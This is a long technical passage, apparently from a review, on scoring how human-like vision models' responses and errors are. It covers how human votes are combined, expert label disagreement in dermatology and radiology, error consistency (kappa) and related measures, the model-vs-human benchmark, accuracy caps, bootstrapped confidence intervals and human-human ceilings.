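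Practice can also shift the results. Ollikka and colleagues trained people on objects that did not appear in the test, but the untimed round reused the pictures from the timed one. They expect this made little difference because the untimed task was so easy. On a harder task, a second viewing could considerably inflate people's scores.

### Combining the answers

Suppose that ten people judge the expression on a face. Five answer "sad", four "neutral" and one "angry". A model answers "neutral". Its score depends on how the tester combines the votes:

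| Human reference | How the tester scores the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 1 if the model answers "sad", otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Response distribution | Share of people who gave the model's answer | 0.4 |
| Ana, who answered "neutral" | 1 if the model agrees with Ana, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Ben, who answered "sad" | 1 if the model agrees with Ben, otherwise 0 | 0 |

Scoring against the most common answer is simple, but a single vote can change the result. If one person had said "neutral" instead of "sad", the model's score would have risen from 0 to 1. Even if the wider population is split in these proportions, a new group of ten has about a 30% chance of preferring "neutral" and a 13% chance of a tie. Scoring by the share of votes for the model's answer is less sensitive, since the same changed vote moves the score only from 0.4 to 0.5. But 0.4 is easy to misread, because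 no answer could have scored more than 0.5 on this face. If the model gives a probability for each expression, the tester can instead measure the distance between those probabilities and the shares of votes.

Combining answers can also make a model look more human than people are. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues scored each model's chosen colour by its distance from the centre of people's choices, relative to how widely those choices spread:

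D = distance from the centre ÷ spread of people's choices in that direction

A colour failed if its D was above about 2.45, which put it outside the range that should contain 95% of human choices. If people's choices have a spread of 0.02 in one direction and 0.05 in another, a colour 0.06 from the centre fails in the first direction (D = 3) and passes in the second (D = 1.2). The researchers also tested each person against everyone else in the same way. For plants, people failed 13% of the time, while SigLIP, a family of models, failed only 3% of the time.

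This doesn't mean SigLIP's colour associations are more human than people's. People's choices scatter around the centre, so a model that always chooses a colour near the centre will fail less often than a real person. A second test compared the average of each model's five best-matching colours with the average of people's choices, and the models often failed 40% to 70% of the time. The researchers conclude that models miss the range of colours people associate with a word, which may be true, but a test that compares averages is weak evidence for it.

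A third option is to compare the model with one person at a time. Deng and colleagues generated 1,678 faces that a classifier could not easily assign to one of two emotions. They showed each face for 200 milliseconds and asked people to choose among six emotions, collecting 22,450 responses. They then tuned three models on the whole group's responses, which improved predictions of people's answers by 5% to 35%. Tuning them further on one person's responses improved predictions of that person's answers by about another 3%. A similar study tuned models to individuals' readings of ambiguous digits.

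The extra gain from tuning a model to one person may be small because individuals differ only slightly in how they read these faces, or because a few hundred responses per person are too few for a model to learn the differences. Some of the gain could also come from the extra training itself. A good check would be to score the tuned model on another person's answers, because any gain specific to the first person should disappear.

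### When experts disagree

A biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous, but a researcher who has only a photograph cannot order one. The reference label is then the combined opinion of a few specialists, so measuring a model's accuracy is almost the same as measuring its alignment with humans. Even when tests are available, they sometimes conflict. In endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, scans, surgery and laboratory analysis often lead to different conclusions, according to *The problem with the ‘truth’*.

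Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, examined the consequences of expert disagreement in a dataset covering 419 skin conditions. In one case, six dermatologists looked at the same photographs. Two ranked hemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) first, and one ranked melanoma (a dangerous cancer) first. Another ranked hemangioma, melanoma and skin tag equally, and the remaining two each preferred something else. The usual method gives a condition one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, then treats the condition with the highest total as the truth.

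Stutz and colleagues treated the totals as uncertain. They generated 1,000 sets of plausible totals for each case, varying them less the more they trusted the dermatologists, and scored each model against the top-ranked condition in every set. In the example, hemangioma and melanoma sometimes swapped places. One model's top three guesses left out melanoma and included the top-ranked condition in only 70% of the sets, while another model's guesses listed both conditions and included the top-ranked one in every set.

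At least a quarter of the cases in the dataset had a seriously uncertain label. Overall accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on which plausible labels the researchers used, enough to change which of two similar models looks better. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk helped, but many cases remained uncertain. Uncertainty about risk matters more to patients than disagreement over a condition's name, because the risk level affects whether they should see a specialist.

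Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, explain why disagreement makes weak and strong readers look alike. If the reference label is the majority opinion, and a new expert is as likely to agree with it as the original experts were, then

expected accuracy of an expert = share of experts who chose the majority answer

On a yes/no question, a coin toss is right half the time, however much the five reference experts agree. A new expert should be right nearly every time when all five agree, but only about 60% of the time when they split three to two. The new expert's lead over the coin toss therefore shrinks from nearly 50 points to about 10, although the expert is no less skilled.

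Results on chest X-rays fitted this prediction well. Five radiologists supplied the labels, and three others took the test. The three averaged 95% accuracy on findings where the five were almost unanimous and 63% where they split three to two. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by more than 22 points at spotting medical devices such as tubes when agreement was high, but were slightly ahead when it was low. A single average over all the X-rays would hide both results, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately by level of agreement.

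The rule for counting a match also affects the result. Dolphin and Knowles compared each of three dermatologists with the other two, then repeated the comparison with a model in that dermatologist's place. Each dermatologist could list up to three conditions, and a model could list as many as the dermatologist it replaced.

| What counts as a match | Dermatologists | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|
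| Any listed condition appears on either colleague's list | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| The first choice appears on either colleague's list | 58.1% | 55.1% |
| Any listed condition appears on both colleagues' lists | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| The first choice is the colleagues' combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% |

The model does as well as the dermatologists under the two strict rules and worse under the two loose ones. With only 78 cases, gaps of a few points could be due to chance. The cases were also harder than average, and the researchers had to infer which dermatologist had given which diagnosis because the public data did not record it. A dermatologist matched the combined first choice of two colleagues less than 30% of the time, so a model can be "on par with dermatologists" without having shown that it can diagnose these cases.

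Better data are scarce. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) simulated nine dermatologists' readings of each image in a widely used collection of about 25,000 skin images, because no public study had recorded how individual experts read those images. The simulation made disagreement depend only on the type of condition, so a textbook melanoma and a puzzling one produced the same spread of opinion.

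Disagreement among experts can be useful information about an image. Cino and colleagues chose 190 hard skin images, which five types of network had all misclassified, and 80 easy ones, which all five had classified correctly. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, also classified the images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement with the reference labels fell from 0.61 on the easy images to 0.08 on the hard ones. Their agreement with one another fell less, from 0.456 to 0.275. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that some hard images had wrong labels or led the experts to make the same mistakes. Poor image quality explains only part of the drop, since it caused the dermatologists trouble with just 18 of the 270 images.

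### Whether a single human reference exists

These results support the objection that a human alignment score doesn't measure anything in particular. If responses change with the participants, the question and the viewing time, there is no single human response for a model to match.

People disagree about some images, but they agree about most ordinary photographs. Stutz and colleagues examined a standard test set of small photographs in ten categories, with about 50 human answers per image, and found that the most popular answer was in any real doubt for only 178 of 10,000 images. Where people do disagree, a score can still describe how well a model matches a stated group under stated conditions. For example, researchers could test the narrow claim that a model matches Spanish speakers under 30 on colour words.

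A more serious worry is that a developer could try several references and publish the most flattering one. Choosing the reference before testing the model would prevent this. Testers can also check whether the ranking of models stays the same under other reasonable references. In the dermatology data, the ranking changed when Stutz and colleagues scored the models on the experts' two or three leading diagnoses instead of only the first. In such cases, testers have to choose the reference based on the model's intended use.

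That decision is easier if the tester knows why people disagreed. The ten votes on the face could differ because of random lapses, such as a slip of the finger, stable differences between people, or real ambiguity in the picture. One vote per person isn't enough to separate these causes, so suppose each person judges the face four times, with other pictures in between. If the person who said "angry" answers "sad" the other three times, the first answer was probably a lapse. If the "sad" and "neutral" voters stick to their answers, they differ reliably in how they read the face. If most people switch between answers, the face is ambiguous.

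People make mistakes even on clear images, so including some helps to distinguish lapses from ambiguity. In the study of unusual poses, people with unlimited time still got 2% of the upright objects wrong, which the researchers attributed mostly to pressing the wrong key or misunderstanding a word. If people waver far more often than that on a particular face, the face itself is probably ambiguous.

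The fair reference depends on why people disagree. If they differ in stable ways, a model tuned to each person could in principle predict all ten votes, and scoring it against one group answer would hide that ability. If the face is ambiguous, tuning to individuals will not predict each vote, and the distribution of votes is the right target. To find out whether stable differences follow culture, age or eyesight, the researcher needs several groups, each large enough to give a reliable distribution. The yellow tractor would have looked like a universal human association if the study had recruited only Spanish speakers and nobody had known about the song.

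For expert tasks, researchers often use adjudication, in which specialists discuss a case or a senior colleague decides it. This can correct oversights, as when one radiologist points out a faint line that the others missed. Stutz and colleagues stress that it cannot remove uncertainty that comes from the image itself, because discussion cannot supply information that the image lacks. Elangovan and colleagues add that an adjudicator's verdict is one more opinion, which a different adjudicator might reverse. Giving the same cases to a second, independent panel would show how often that happens. Where the panels keep disagreeing, the spread of expert opinion is a better reference than a single label, which would be falsely precise.

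## Scoring whether models and people make the same errors

A tester who has human responses for reference can check, image by image, whether a model makes errors where people do. The usual score is error consistency (κ), which Geirhos and colleagues adapted from Cohen's kappa. It compares two observers, each either a person or a model, who must have responded to the same images.

### Error consistency, step by step

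The tester marks each response right or wrong against the reference label, then counts how often the two observers had the same result:

observed agreement = (images both got right + images both got wrong) ÷ all images

This number is high for any two accurate observers. If each is 95% accurate, they agree on at least 90% of images even if they never fail on the same one. The tester therefore needs to know how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are right is p₁p₂ and the chance that both are wrong is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

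expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

Suppose a person and two models each get 90 of 100 images right. Each model's expected agreement with the person is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Model A shares eight of the person's ten errors, and model B shares one.

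| | Both right | Only person right | Only model right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.96 | 0.14 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.78 |
| Model B | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 ÷ 0.18 = 0 |

Model B shares one error with the person, which is the number expected by chance, because a model that fails on a random tenth of the images will fail on about one of the ten that the person got wrong. If Model B shared none of the person's errors, the observed agreement would be 0.80 and κ would be −0.11.

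*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of images on which one would have to copy whether the other was right or wrong, while responding independently on the rest. If model A copied the person on 78% of images, it would on average reproduce 7.8 of the person's ten errors by copying and match another 0.2 by chance.

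Athreya and Malladi rewrite the formula to show that κ rises with the covariance between a model's success on each image and the share of people who get that image right. A high κ therefore means the model tends to fail on the images people find hard.

κ is undefined when both observers are perfect, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. If only one is perfect, κ is 0 however many errors the other makes. κ also cannot reach 1 when the two accuracies differ, and it is imprecise when there are few images.

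Real experiments give κ values well below model A's. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, Geirhos and colleagues found an average κ of 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. The gap is partly due to the network's much lower accuracy, which depends on which label counts as correct. For these pictures the correct label was the shape, so classifying a cat with elephant skin as an elephant counted as an error.

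### Which wrong answer each observer gave

If two observers are both right about an image, they gave the same answer, and if only one is right, they gave different answers. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes that there is only one way to be right but many ways to be wrong, so two observers who are both wrong may or may not have given the same answer. κ counts the image as agreement in either case.

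*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical systems with almost the same accuracy, one that mistakes bears for cats and another that mistakes bears for books. If both systems misclassify exactly the same images, they have the same κ with a given person.

Their remedy is misclassification agreement, which uses only the images that both observers got wrong. Let s be the share of those images on which the two gave the same wrong answer. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the shares on which the first and second observer gave answer i. Then

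e = Σ aᵢbᵢ

misclassification agreement = (s − e) ÷ (1 − e)

Here e is the matching that chance would produce, given how often each observer uses each answer.

Suppose the eight photographs that model A and the person both misclassify are all of bears, and the person calls four of them cats and four dogs. Model A also answers "cat" four times and "dog" four times, and matches the person on six of the eight. Then s is 0.75, e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and misclassification agreement is 0.5. If the model had answered "book" for all eight bears, s, e and misclassification agreement would all be 0, though κ is 0.78 in both cases.

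Xu and colleagues compare scoring shared errors to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be ambiguous. Similarly, when two observers make the same mistake about an image, the cause may be a misleading picture more than a similarity in how they see.

The chance correction can also leave a perfect match without a score. If the person and the model both called all eight bears cats, s and e would both equal 1 and the score would be undefined. Misclassification agreement therefore needs a fair number of shared errors and some variety in the wrong answers.

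### Comparing confusions by category

Xu and colleagues designed class-level error similarity for cases where a tester doesn't have two observers' responses to the same images. For example, an old experiment may have published only a confusion matrix, a table of how often people mistook each category for each of the others.

For each true category, the tester counts an observer's wrong answers, adds 0.5 to the count for every possible answer so that none is zero, and converts the counts to shares. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then measures how far apart the two observers' shares are. If pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares for answer j, and mⱼ is the average of the two,

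divergence = ½ Σ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ ÷ mⱼ) + ½ Σ qⱼ log₂(qⱼ ÷ mⱼ)

This is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The tester combines the categories, giving category i a weight wᵢ that grows with the number of errors in it:

distance = Σ wᵢ × divergenceᵢ

class-level error similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + distance)

Suppose a person misreads ten bears, five as cats and five as dogs. Without the added 0.5s, the divergence is 0.31 for a model that calls all ten of its misread bears cats and 1 for a model that calls them all books. If there are no errors in other categories and the weights add up to 1, the similarities are 0.76 and 0.5.

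The paper defines the weights wᵢ in two ways. In the main text, wᵢ is the number of errors the two observers made in the category, while in the appendix it is that number divided by their total errors. With 100 errors in total and a divergence of 0.2 in every category, the first definition gives a similarity of 0.05 and the second gives 0.83. The first definition also gives a lower similarity when the observers make more errors, even if the divergences stay the same. A published score therefore means little unless it is reported with the definition used.

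Both definitions are unreliable when there are few errors. In a test with 16 categories, adding 0.5 to the count for each answer amounts to adding eight imaginary errors. If a person misreads one bear as a cat and a model misreads one bear as a book, the added counts reduce the divergence from 1 to 0.04. Two observers who rarely err will therefore seem to make similar errors, whatever their answers were.

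| Measure | What it needs | When it is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | Whether each response was right, for the same images | Either observer makes almost no errors, or people are guessing |
| Misclassification agreement | Both observers' answers to the same images | There are few shared errors, or almost all have the same wrong answer |
| Class-level error similarity | Counts of wrong answers for each true category; the images may differ | There are few errors in each category |

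### How the measures differ in practice

Xu and colleagues calculated all three measures for pairs of people and models on 14 sets of altered images. Many pairs had a high κ but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted images where both observers did badly. Others, mostly accurate pairs with few shared errors, had moderate or high misclassification agreement but a very low κ. The measures therefore differ partly because of how hard the images are.

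There is also some evidence that misclassification agreement can detect real differences that κ misses. On a set of difficult natural photographs, the internal activity of Inception, an older network, differed from that of other networks of the same broad type. Misclassification agreement also showed this difference, while κ was less effective at detecting it. The comparison involved only models because the researchers had no recordings of people's brain activity, so it doesn't establish that misclassification agreement reveals how people process images.

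In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues found that the type of distortion also matters. People shown pictures with very low contrast agreed closely on which ones they could recognise but seldom gave the same wrong answer. One of the milder distortions had the opposite effect, with a fairly low κ and exceptionally high misclassification agreement, both between people and between people and models. A tester who reported only κ would miss these shared errors. The researchers suggest that mild distortions often create "false leads", which draw several observers to the same mistake.

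Both scores drop sharply when nobody can recognise the pictures. In 11 of the 65 distortion conditions, people's accuracy was not reliably above chance, so a low score in those conditions doesn't show whether a model sees as people do.

The class-level measure let the researchers compare people's confusions across distortions, even though the images differed. Conditions of similar difficulty produced more similar confusions than conditions that shared a type of distortion. The researchers caution that some of the similarity among the easier conditions may be due to chance, because people made few errors in them.

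### The model-vs-human test set

Both these studies used model-vs-human, a collection of altered images and human responses that has become standard for this kind of comparison. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) released it with software for testing new models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*.

The benchmark has 17 datasets, each with its own kind of alteration. Five contain sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs restyled as paintings, or pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The other twelve contain images with changes such as blur, noise, rotation or reduced contrast, often at several strengths.

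Ninety observers gave 85,120 responses in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that limits further visual processing, and then clicked on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. Everyone tested on a dataset saw the same images. In earlier data for twelve of the datasets, observers had not all seen the same images, so the researchers had to collect new responses to compare them image by image.

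They preferred a few people doing many trials in the laboratory to a large online sample, because they could control the screen, viewing distance and timing, and check everyone's eyesight. But each of the twelve datasets with graded or paired changes has responses from only four people. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with distorted images, gave each participant different images, so it has only one human response per image. That is enough to calculate κ between a model and people, but not between two people.

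Models trained on ImageNet classify images into 1,000 categories, so their answers must be converted to the test's 16 everyday categories. These cover 227 of the 1,000, including many breeds of dog. For each everyday category, the software averages the probabilities of the ImageNet categories that belong to it, and the everyday category with the highest average becomes the model's answer. Suppose a model gives 100 dog breeds a probability of 0.004 each and five kinds of cat 0.06 each. Adding the probabilities would favour "dog", by 0.4 to 0.3, only because the list has more breeds of dog than kinds of cat. Averaging gives "cat", which makes sense because all 16 categories are equally common in the test.

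### From many conditions to one score

A condition is one version of an alteration, such as 10% contrast. The software excludes the easiest condition of each of the twelve graded or paired alterations. It also excludes any condition in which people average below 20% correct; guessing would give about 6%. For contrast, this leaves five of the eight levels, from 50% down to 5%.

The software then calculates κ between the model and each person separately within each condition. It averages these values within each dataset, and finally averages the 17 datasets:

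score = average over datasets of (average over people and conditions of κ)

Suppose one dataset has two contrast levels and two people, with κ values of 0.2 and 0.3 at the first level and 0.4 and 0.5 at the second. Its average is 0.35. If the only other dataset has one condition and an average of 0.15, the final score is 0.25.

Calculating κ within each condition matters because pooling easy and hard images can make unrelated errors look related. For example, two observers whose errors are unrelated within each condition might both be 90% accurate on mildly distorted images and 30% accurate on an equal number of badly distorted ones. Within each group, κ is 0. When the images are pooled, observed agreement is 0.70 and expected agreement is 0.52, so κ is 0.38, even though the observers share only a tendency to do worse on badly distorted images.

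Weighting every dataset equally is a simple choice, but it makes the 160 silhouettes each person saw count as much as the 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures. Three of the 17 datasets use variants of one distortion, called Eidolon, so that distortion contributes 18% of the score. The average also doesn't show whether a model resembles people on sketches but not on noisy photographs, so testers should publish the 17 separate values with it.

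The benchmark's overall ranking averages a model's ranks on κ, observed agreement, and how closely its accuracy matches people's. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, had the highest observed agreement of the 52 models tested, at 0.764, but one of the lowest κ values, at 0.169. Its high agreement came mostly from being right so often, and κ is the only one of the three measures that corrects for this.

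## Making error scores comparable across models and tests

A κ of 0.2 between a model and a person suggests that they fail on largely different images. But the score can also be low because the model is much more accurate than the person, because the images were too hard for anyone, or because the person answered carelessly. If the test was short, the score may be low by chance. A tester has to account for each of these before comparing κ across models or tests.

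### Unequal accuracy caps the score

Suppose a person names 75 of 100 images correctly and a model names 95. The model makes only five errors, so the most it can do to resemble the person is to make all five on images that the person also got wrong. Both are then right on 75 images and wrong on five, and observed agreement is 0.80. Expected agreement is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725, so

κ = (0.80 − 0.725) ÷ (1 − 0.725) ≈ 0.27

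No model with 95% accuracy can score higher against this person, and the cap gets tighter as the model improves:

| Model's accuracy | Highest possible κ with a person at 75% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 1.00 |
| 85% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.27 |
| 99% | 0.06 |

The first row shows that the accuracies themselves matter as well as the gap between them, since 55% and 95% are equally far from 75%. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) derives a limit from the gap alone. If the accuracies differ by d, κ cannot exceed (1 − d)² ÷ (1 + d²), which is 0.62 for a gap of 20 points. Two observers can reach that limit only if their accuracies are equally far above and below 50%, for example at 40% and 60%.

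The cap is partly fair, because a model that recognises 20 images that the person gets wrong isn't responding as the person does. But κ combines this difference with a separate matter, whether the model's remaining errors are human-like. A κ of 0.27 could come from the 95% model above, whose every error is also a human error, or from a 75% model that shares about 11 of the person's 25 errors, when chance alone would give about six.

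This matters for the best-known finding in the field, that people agree with each other more than models agree with people. People tend to have similar accuracies, so the cap on κ between two people is usually high. Klein and colleagues plotted the accuracies behind the model-vs-human scores and found much larger differences between models and people, so differences in accuracy alone explain some of the gap in κ. Qian and colleagues saw the same pattern in responses to edge drawings, where κ was low whenever the two accuracies were far apart. They suggest that this could also help explain why models trained on very large datasets, which do better on distorted images, appeared more human-like.

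In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the model-vs-human images before showing them to a vision-language model. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, which is the human average, and its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37. They also found that related models tended to reach their highest κ when their accuracy matched people's. Matching accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because accuracies of 72% and 78% still allow a κ as high as 0.84. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to blur removing fine detail that people cannot use in a 200-millisecond glimpse.

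The simplest remedy is to publish both accuracies, and the cap they imply, next to κ. A tester could also rescale κ between its lowest and highest possible values, as Safak proposed in 2020. A model that scores 0.20 under a cap of 0.27 has reached about 73% of what was possible. But rescaling magnifies noise when the cap is low. At 99% accuracy the cap is 0.06, so a chance fluctuation of 0.03 in κ moves the rescaled score by half its range.

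Klein and colleagues advise against dropping conditions from a benchmark when a model's accuracy on them is far from people's, because each model would then be tested on a different set of conditions.

Shared response biases can inflate κ even when models' accuracies are matched. If two models both answer "dog" too readily, they will be right about dogs and wrong about many of the same cats and bears, so their κ will be high even if they have little else in common. Qian and colleagues found strong biases of this kind in networks' answers to edge drawings and traced them to the standard method of averaging the probabilities of ImageNet categories to get an everyday category. When they replaced this method with a classifier trained on the everyday categories, the very high κ values between networks largely disappeared.

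Their alternative, decision variable correlation, is not affected by such biases. For two categories, such as cats and dogs, it finds the combination of a model's internal signals that best separates them. This gives each image a number for how strongly the signals favour "cat" over "dog". The score is the correlation of these numbers between two observers, so it doesn't depend on how much evidence either one requires before answering "dog". However, the method needs recordings of internal activity, and Qian and colleagues used recordings from monkeys. An older version needs only the observers' answers, but it works only when there are two answers to choose from.

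### κ as a share of copied responses

The copying interpretation of κ from Klein and colleagues follows directly from the formula when the two accuracies are equal. If a model copies the person's results on a share c of the images, the two always agree on those images and agree at the chance rate on the others:

observed agreement = c + (1 − c) × expected agreement

Putting this into the formula for κ leaves κ = c.

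When the accuracies differ, a correction factor enters. With p for the person's accuracy and q for the model's,

κ = c × f, where f = [1 − p² − (1 − p)²] ÷ [1 − pq − (1 − p)(1 − q)]

For a person with 75% accuracy and a model with 95%, f is 0.375 ÷ 0.275, or about 1.36. The model can copy at most 20% of the person's responses, because a quarter of the copied responses are wrong, which accounts for the model's entire 5% error rate. The highest κ is therefore 0.2 × 1.36 ≈ 0.27, the same cap as before.

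The factor also depends on who copies whom. If the person copied the model instead, a κ of 0.27 would mean they copied 79% of its responses. So when the accuracies are unequal, the same κ can correspond to more than one share of copied responses.

To avoid this, Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images on which people are right half the time. With p = 0.5, the factor f is always 1, and κ equals the share of the person's responses that a model copies, whatever the model's accuracy. This makes κ easier to interpret but doesn't remove the cap. A model with 95% accuracy could copy at most 10% of the person's responses, so its κ could not exceed 0.10. The advice also makes no sense for a test with two possible answers, where people would get 50% by guessing.

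They generally advise aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, which is common in psychophysics because it keeps participants motivated, and staying below 90%. The two recommendations conflict, but the drawback of choosing 75% is modest. For models between 75% and 95% accurate, f stays between 1 and 1.36, so κ exceeds the copying share by about a third at most.

### How many images a reliable score needs

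A single image can change κ considerably. In the earlier example, model A shared eight of the person's ten errors and had a κ of 0.78. If it had recognised one of those eight images, κ would have fallen to 0.71.

Researchers can estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data they already have. If a test has 100 images, they draw 100 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some images appear several times and others not at all. They keep both observers' results with each image drawn and calculate κ for the new set. They repeat this thousands of times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the κ values is a 95% confidence interval.

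Klein and colleagues estimated confidence intervals for κ using simulated observers with a true κ of 0.5. With 400 images, the interval was still about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference in κ that Geirhos and colleagues had found between people and machines. Intervals are wider when both observers are very accurate, because there are few errors to compare. For a true κ of 0.5 measured on 1,000 images, the standard large-sample formula gives an interval of about ±0.06 if both observers are 75% accurate and ±0.12 if both are 95% accurate. Short tests with very accurate observers also tend to underestimate κ, because κ is 0 in any resample where one observer makes no errors.

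The researchers applied the bootstrap to the 52 models in the original model-vs-human comparison, repeating the benchmark's whole chain of averages for each of 10,000 resamples. People's κ with one another stayed above any model's κ with people, so the main finding held up. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The resampled rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.88 with the original one. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap, so in a typical resample about 94% of the 1,326 pairs kept their order and about 80 pairs swapped. (The paper gives 88%, which is τ rather than the share.) The ranking can therefore be used to separate the top models from the bottom ones, but not to determine which of two neighbours is more human-like.

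The Brain-Score ranking includes κ scores based on the same human data. It doesn't store models' responses to individual images, so Klein and colleagues could not resample them. They used the copying model to simulate responses that would produce each published score, and assumed that each model's accuracy was in the middle of the range its score allowed. A model trained with CLIP, a method for matching images to text, ranked first. The other models' intervals were so wide that any of the rest of the top ten could have been second.

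Two models may differ in how human-like they are even when their intervals overlap. As Athreya and Malladi point out, all models in a test are given the same images, so a tester can calculate κ for both models on each resample of the images and record the difference. If a resample contains many images that people find confusing, both scores shift together and the difference changes less. An interval for the difference is therefore usually narrower than the two separate intervals suggest, and some neighbours in the model-vs-human ranking might be distinguishable.

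Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, but more images don't make up for having few observers. Many of the model-vs-human datasets have responses from only four people, and resampling images cannot show how much the score would change with four different people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-factor bootstrap, which resamples participants as well as images. This suits the study, which had 60 participants and ten judgements of each image. With four people, resampling participants gives only a rough idea of how much people vary.

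### Putting distortions on one scale of difficulty

Even with plenty of images, two tests may not be comparable because one is harder. Distortions have no common unit, so a researcher can't tell from the settings alone whether a picture at 10% contrast is harder to recognise than one with a blur seven pixels wide. Averaging over all the strengths of a distortion mixes easy pictures with impossible ones.

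In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues place distortions on a single scale according to how much they lower people's accuracy. They first convert each participant's accuracy a to a logit, ln(a ÷ (1 − a)), because accuracies on clear images bunch up just below 100% and logits spread them out more evenly. They then use Glass's Δ, a standard measure of the size of an effect:

Δ = (average logit on distorted images − average logit on undistorted images) ÷ standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images

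On undistorted images the average logit was 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If people get 80% right under some distortion, the logit is 1.39 and Δ is −2.7. If they get 50% right, the logit is 0 and Δ is −7.6. The standard deviation comes only from the undistorted images, so a distortion doesn't look milder just because it affects some people much more than others.

By fitting overlapping bell curves to the scores, the researchers found four groups of conditions, which they call reference, near, far and extreme. Reference conditions are about as easy as clear photographs. Near conditions lower accuracy moderately, and far conditions lower it severely. The extreme group contains exactly the conditions in which people did no better than chance, and the researchers leave it out of comparisons with models. The far group is the least well defined, because few conditions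 fall in that range. Conditions that look very different can be similarly hard for people. For example, one strength of blur lowers people's accuracy about as much as one strength of a filter that leaves only fine detail.

Difficulty changed which models looked human-like. Xu and colleagues compared 31 models of three broad types: convolutional networks, which analyse an image through small local filters; transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly; and vision-language models. For each condition, they averaged a model's κ and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people.

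| | Order of model types, most human-like first |
|---|---|
| Near conditions | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, then transformers |
| Far conditions | Vision-language models and transformers, then convolutional networks |

The paper's introduction swaps convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract, statistical tests and discussion all support the order given here. In near conditions, transformers had a higher κ than convolutional networks only on blurred images. In far conditions, convolutional networks' κ fell almost to zero on blurred and noisy images. A single average over all strengths would have hidden this reversal.

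The result is weaker evidence about the designs themselves, because the vision-language models learned from different and much larger collections of images. The researchers say they cannot separate the effect of design from that of training. They also count EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the nine transformers, although one model is unlikely to have produced the reversal.

Making tests equally hard for people doesn't make them equally hard for models. People were often more accurate than the models on severely blurred images, so unequal accuracy limited κ there too. The convolutional networks' collapse could partly reflect how few of these images they recognised.

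### How closely people agree with each other

Even on a long test with matched accuracies, a model should not be expected to reach a κ of 1, because people don't reach 1 with each other. On model-vs-human, the average κ between two people is 0.43. This value, the human-human ceiling, is the reference point for a model's score. The blurred-image model's κ of 0.37 is close to that ceiling, though well below 1.

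The obvious way to compute the ceiling is to score every pair of people and average the results. Athreya and Malladi did this for the ten people who had named silhouettes and got 0.489. Individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so a ceiling based on only two or three people could vary widely depending on who they were. They also scored each person against the average of the other nine, which is closer to how they scored their models, and got almost the same average, 0.487.

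The choice of human ceiling can matter on other tests. Reznik and colleagues asked people to choose between two names for computer-generated images. Two people gave the same answer 81.3% of the time, but the majority answer of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, depending on the subset of images. The majority is a better predictor than one person because it cancels out individual slips. On average, 17 models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, well below both ceilings, but a model at 83% would have been above the first and below the second.

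When people's responses are averages or probabilities instead of single answers, researchers usually split the participants into two halves and correlate the halves. They can then correct a model's correlation for noise with a formula from Rajalingham and colleagues:

corrected correlation = r(model, people) ÷ √(r(model, model) × r(people, people))

Here r(people, people) is the correlation between the two halves, and r(model, model) is the correlation between repeated runs of the model. If a model always gives the same response, r(model, model) is 1. In that case, a correlation of 0.45 between model and people and 0.81 between the halves gives a corrected value of 0.45 ÷ √0.81 = 0.5. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) more cautiously reports the uncorrected correlation and shows the correlation between the human halves beside it as the ceiling.

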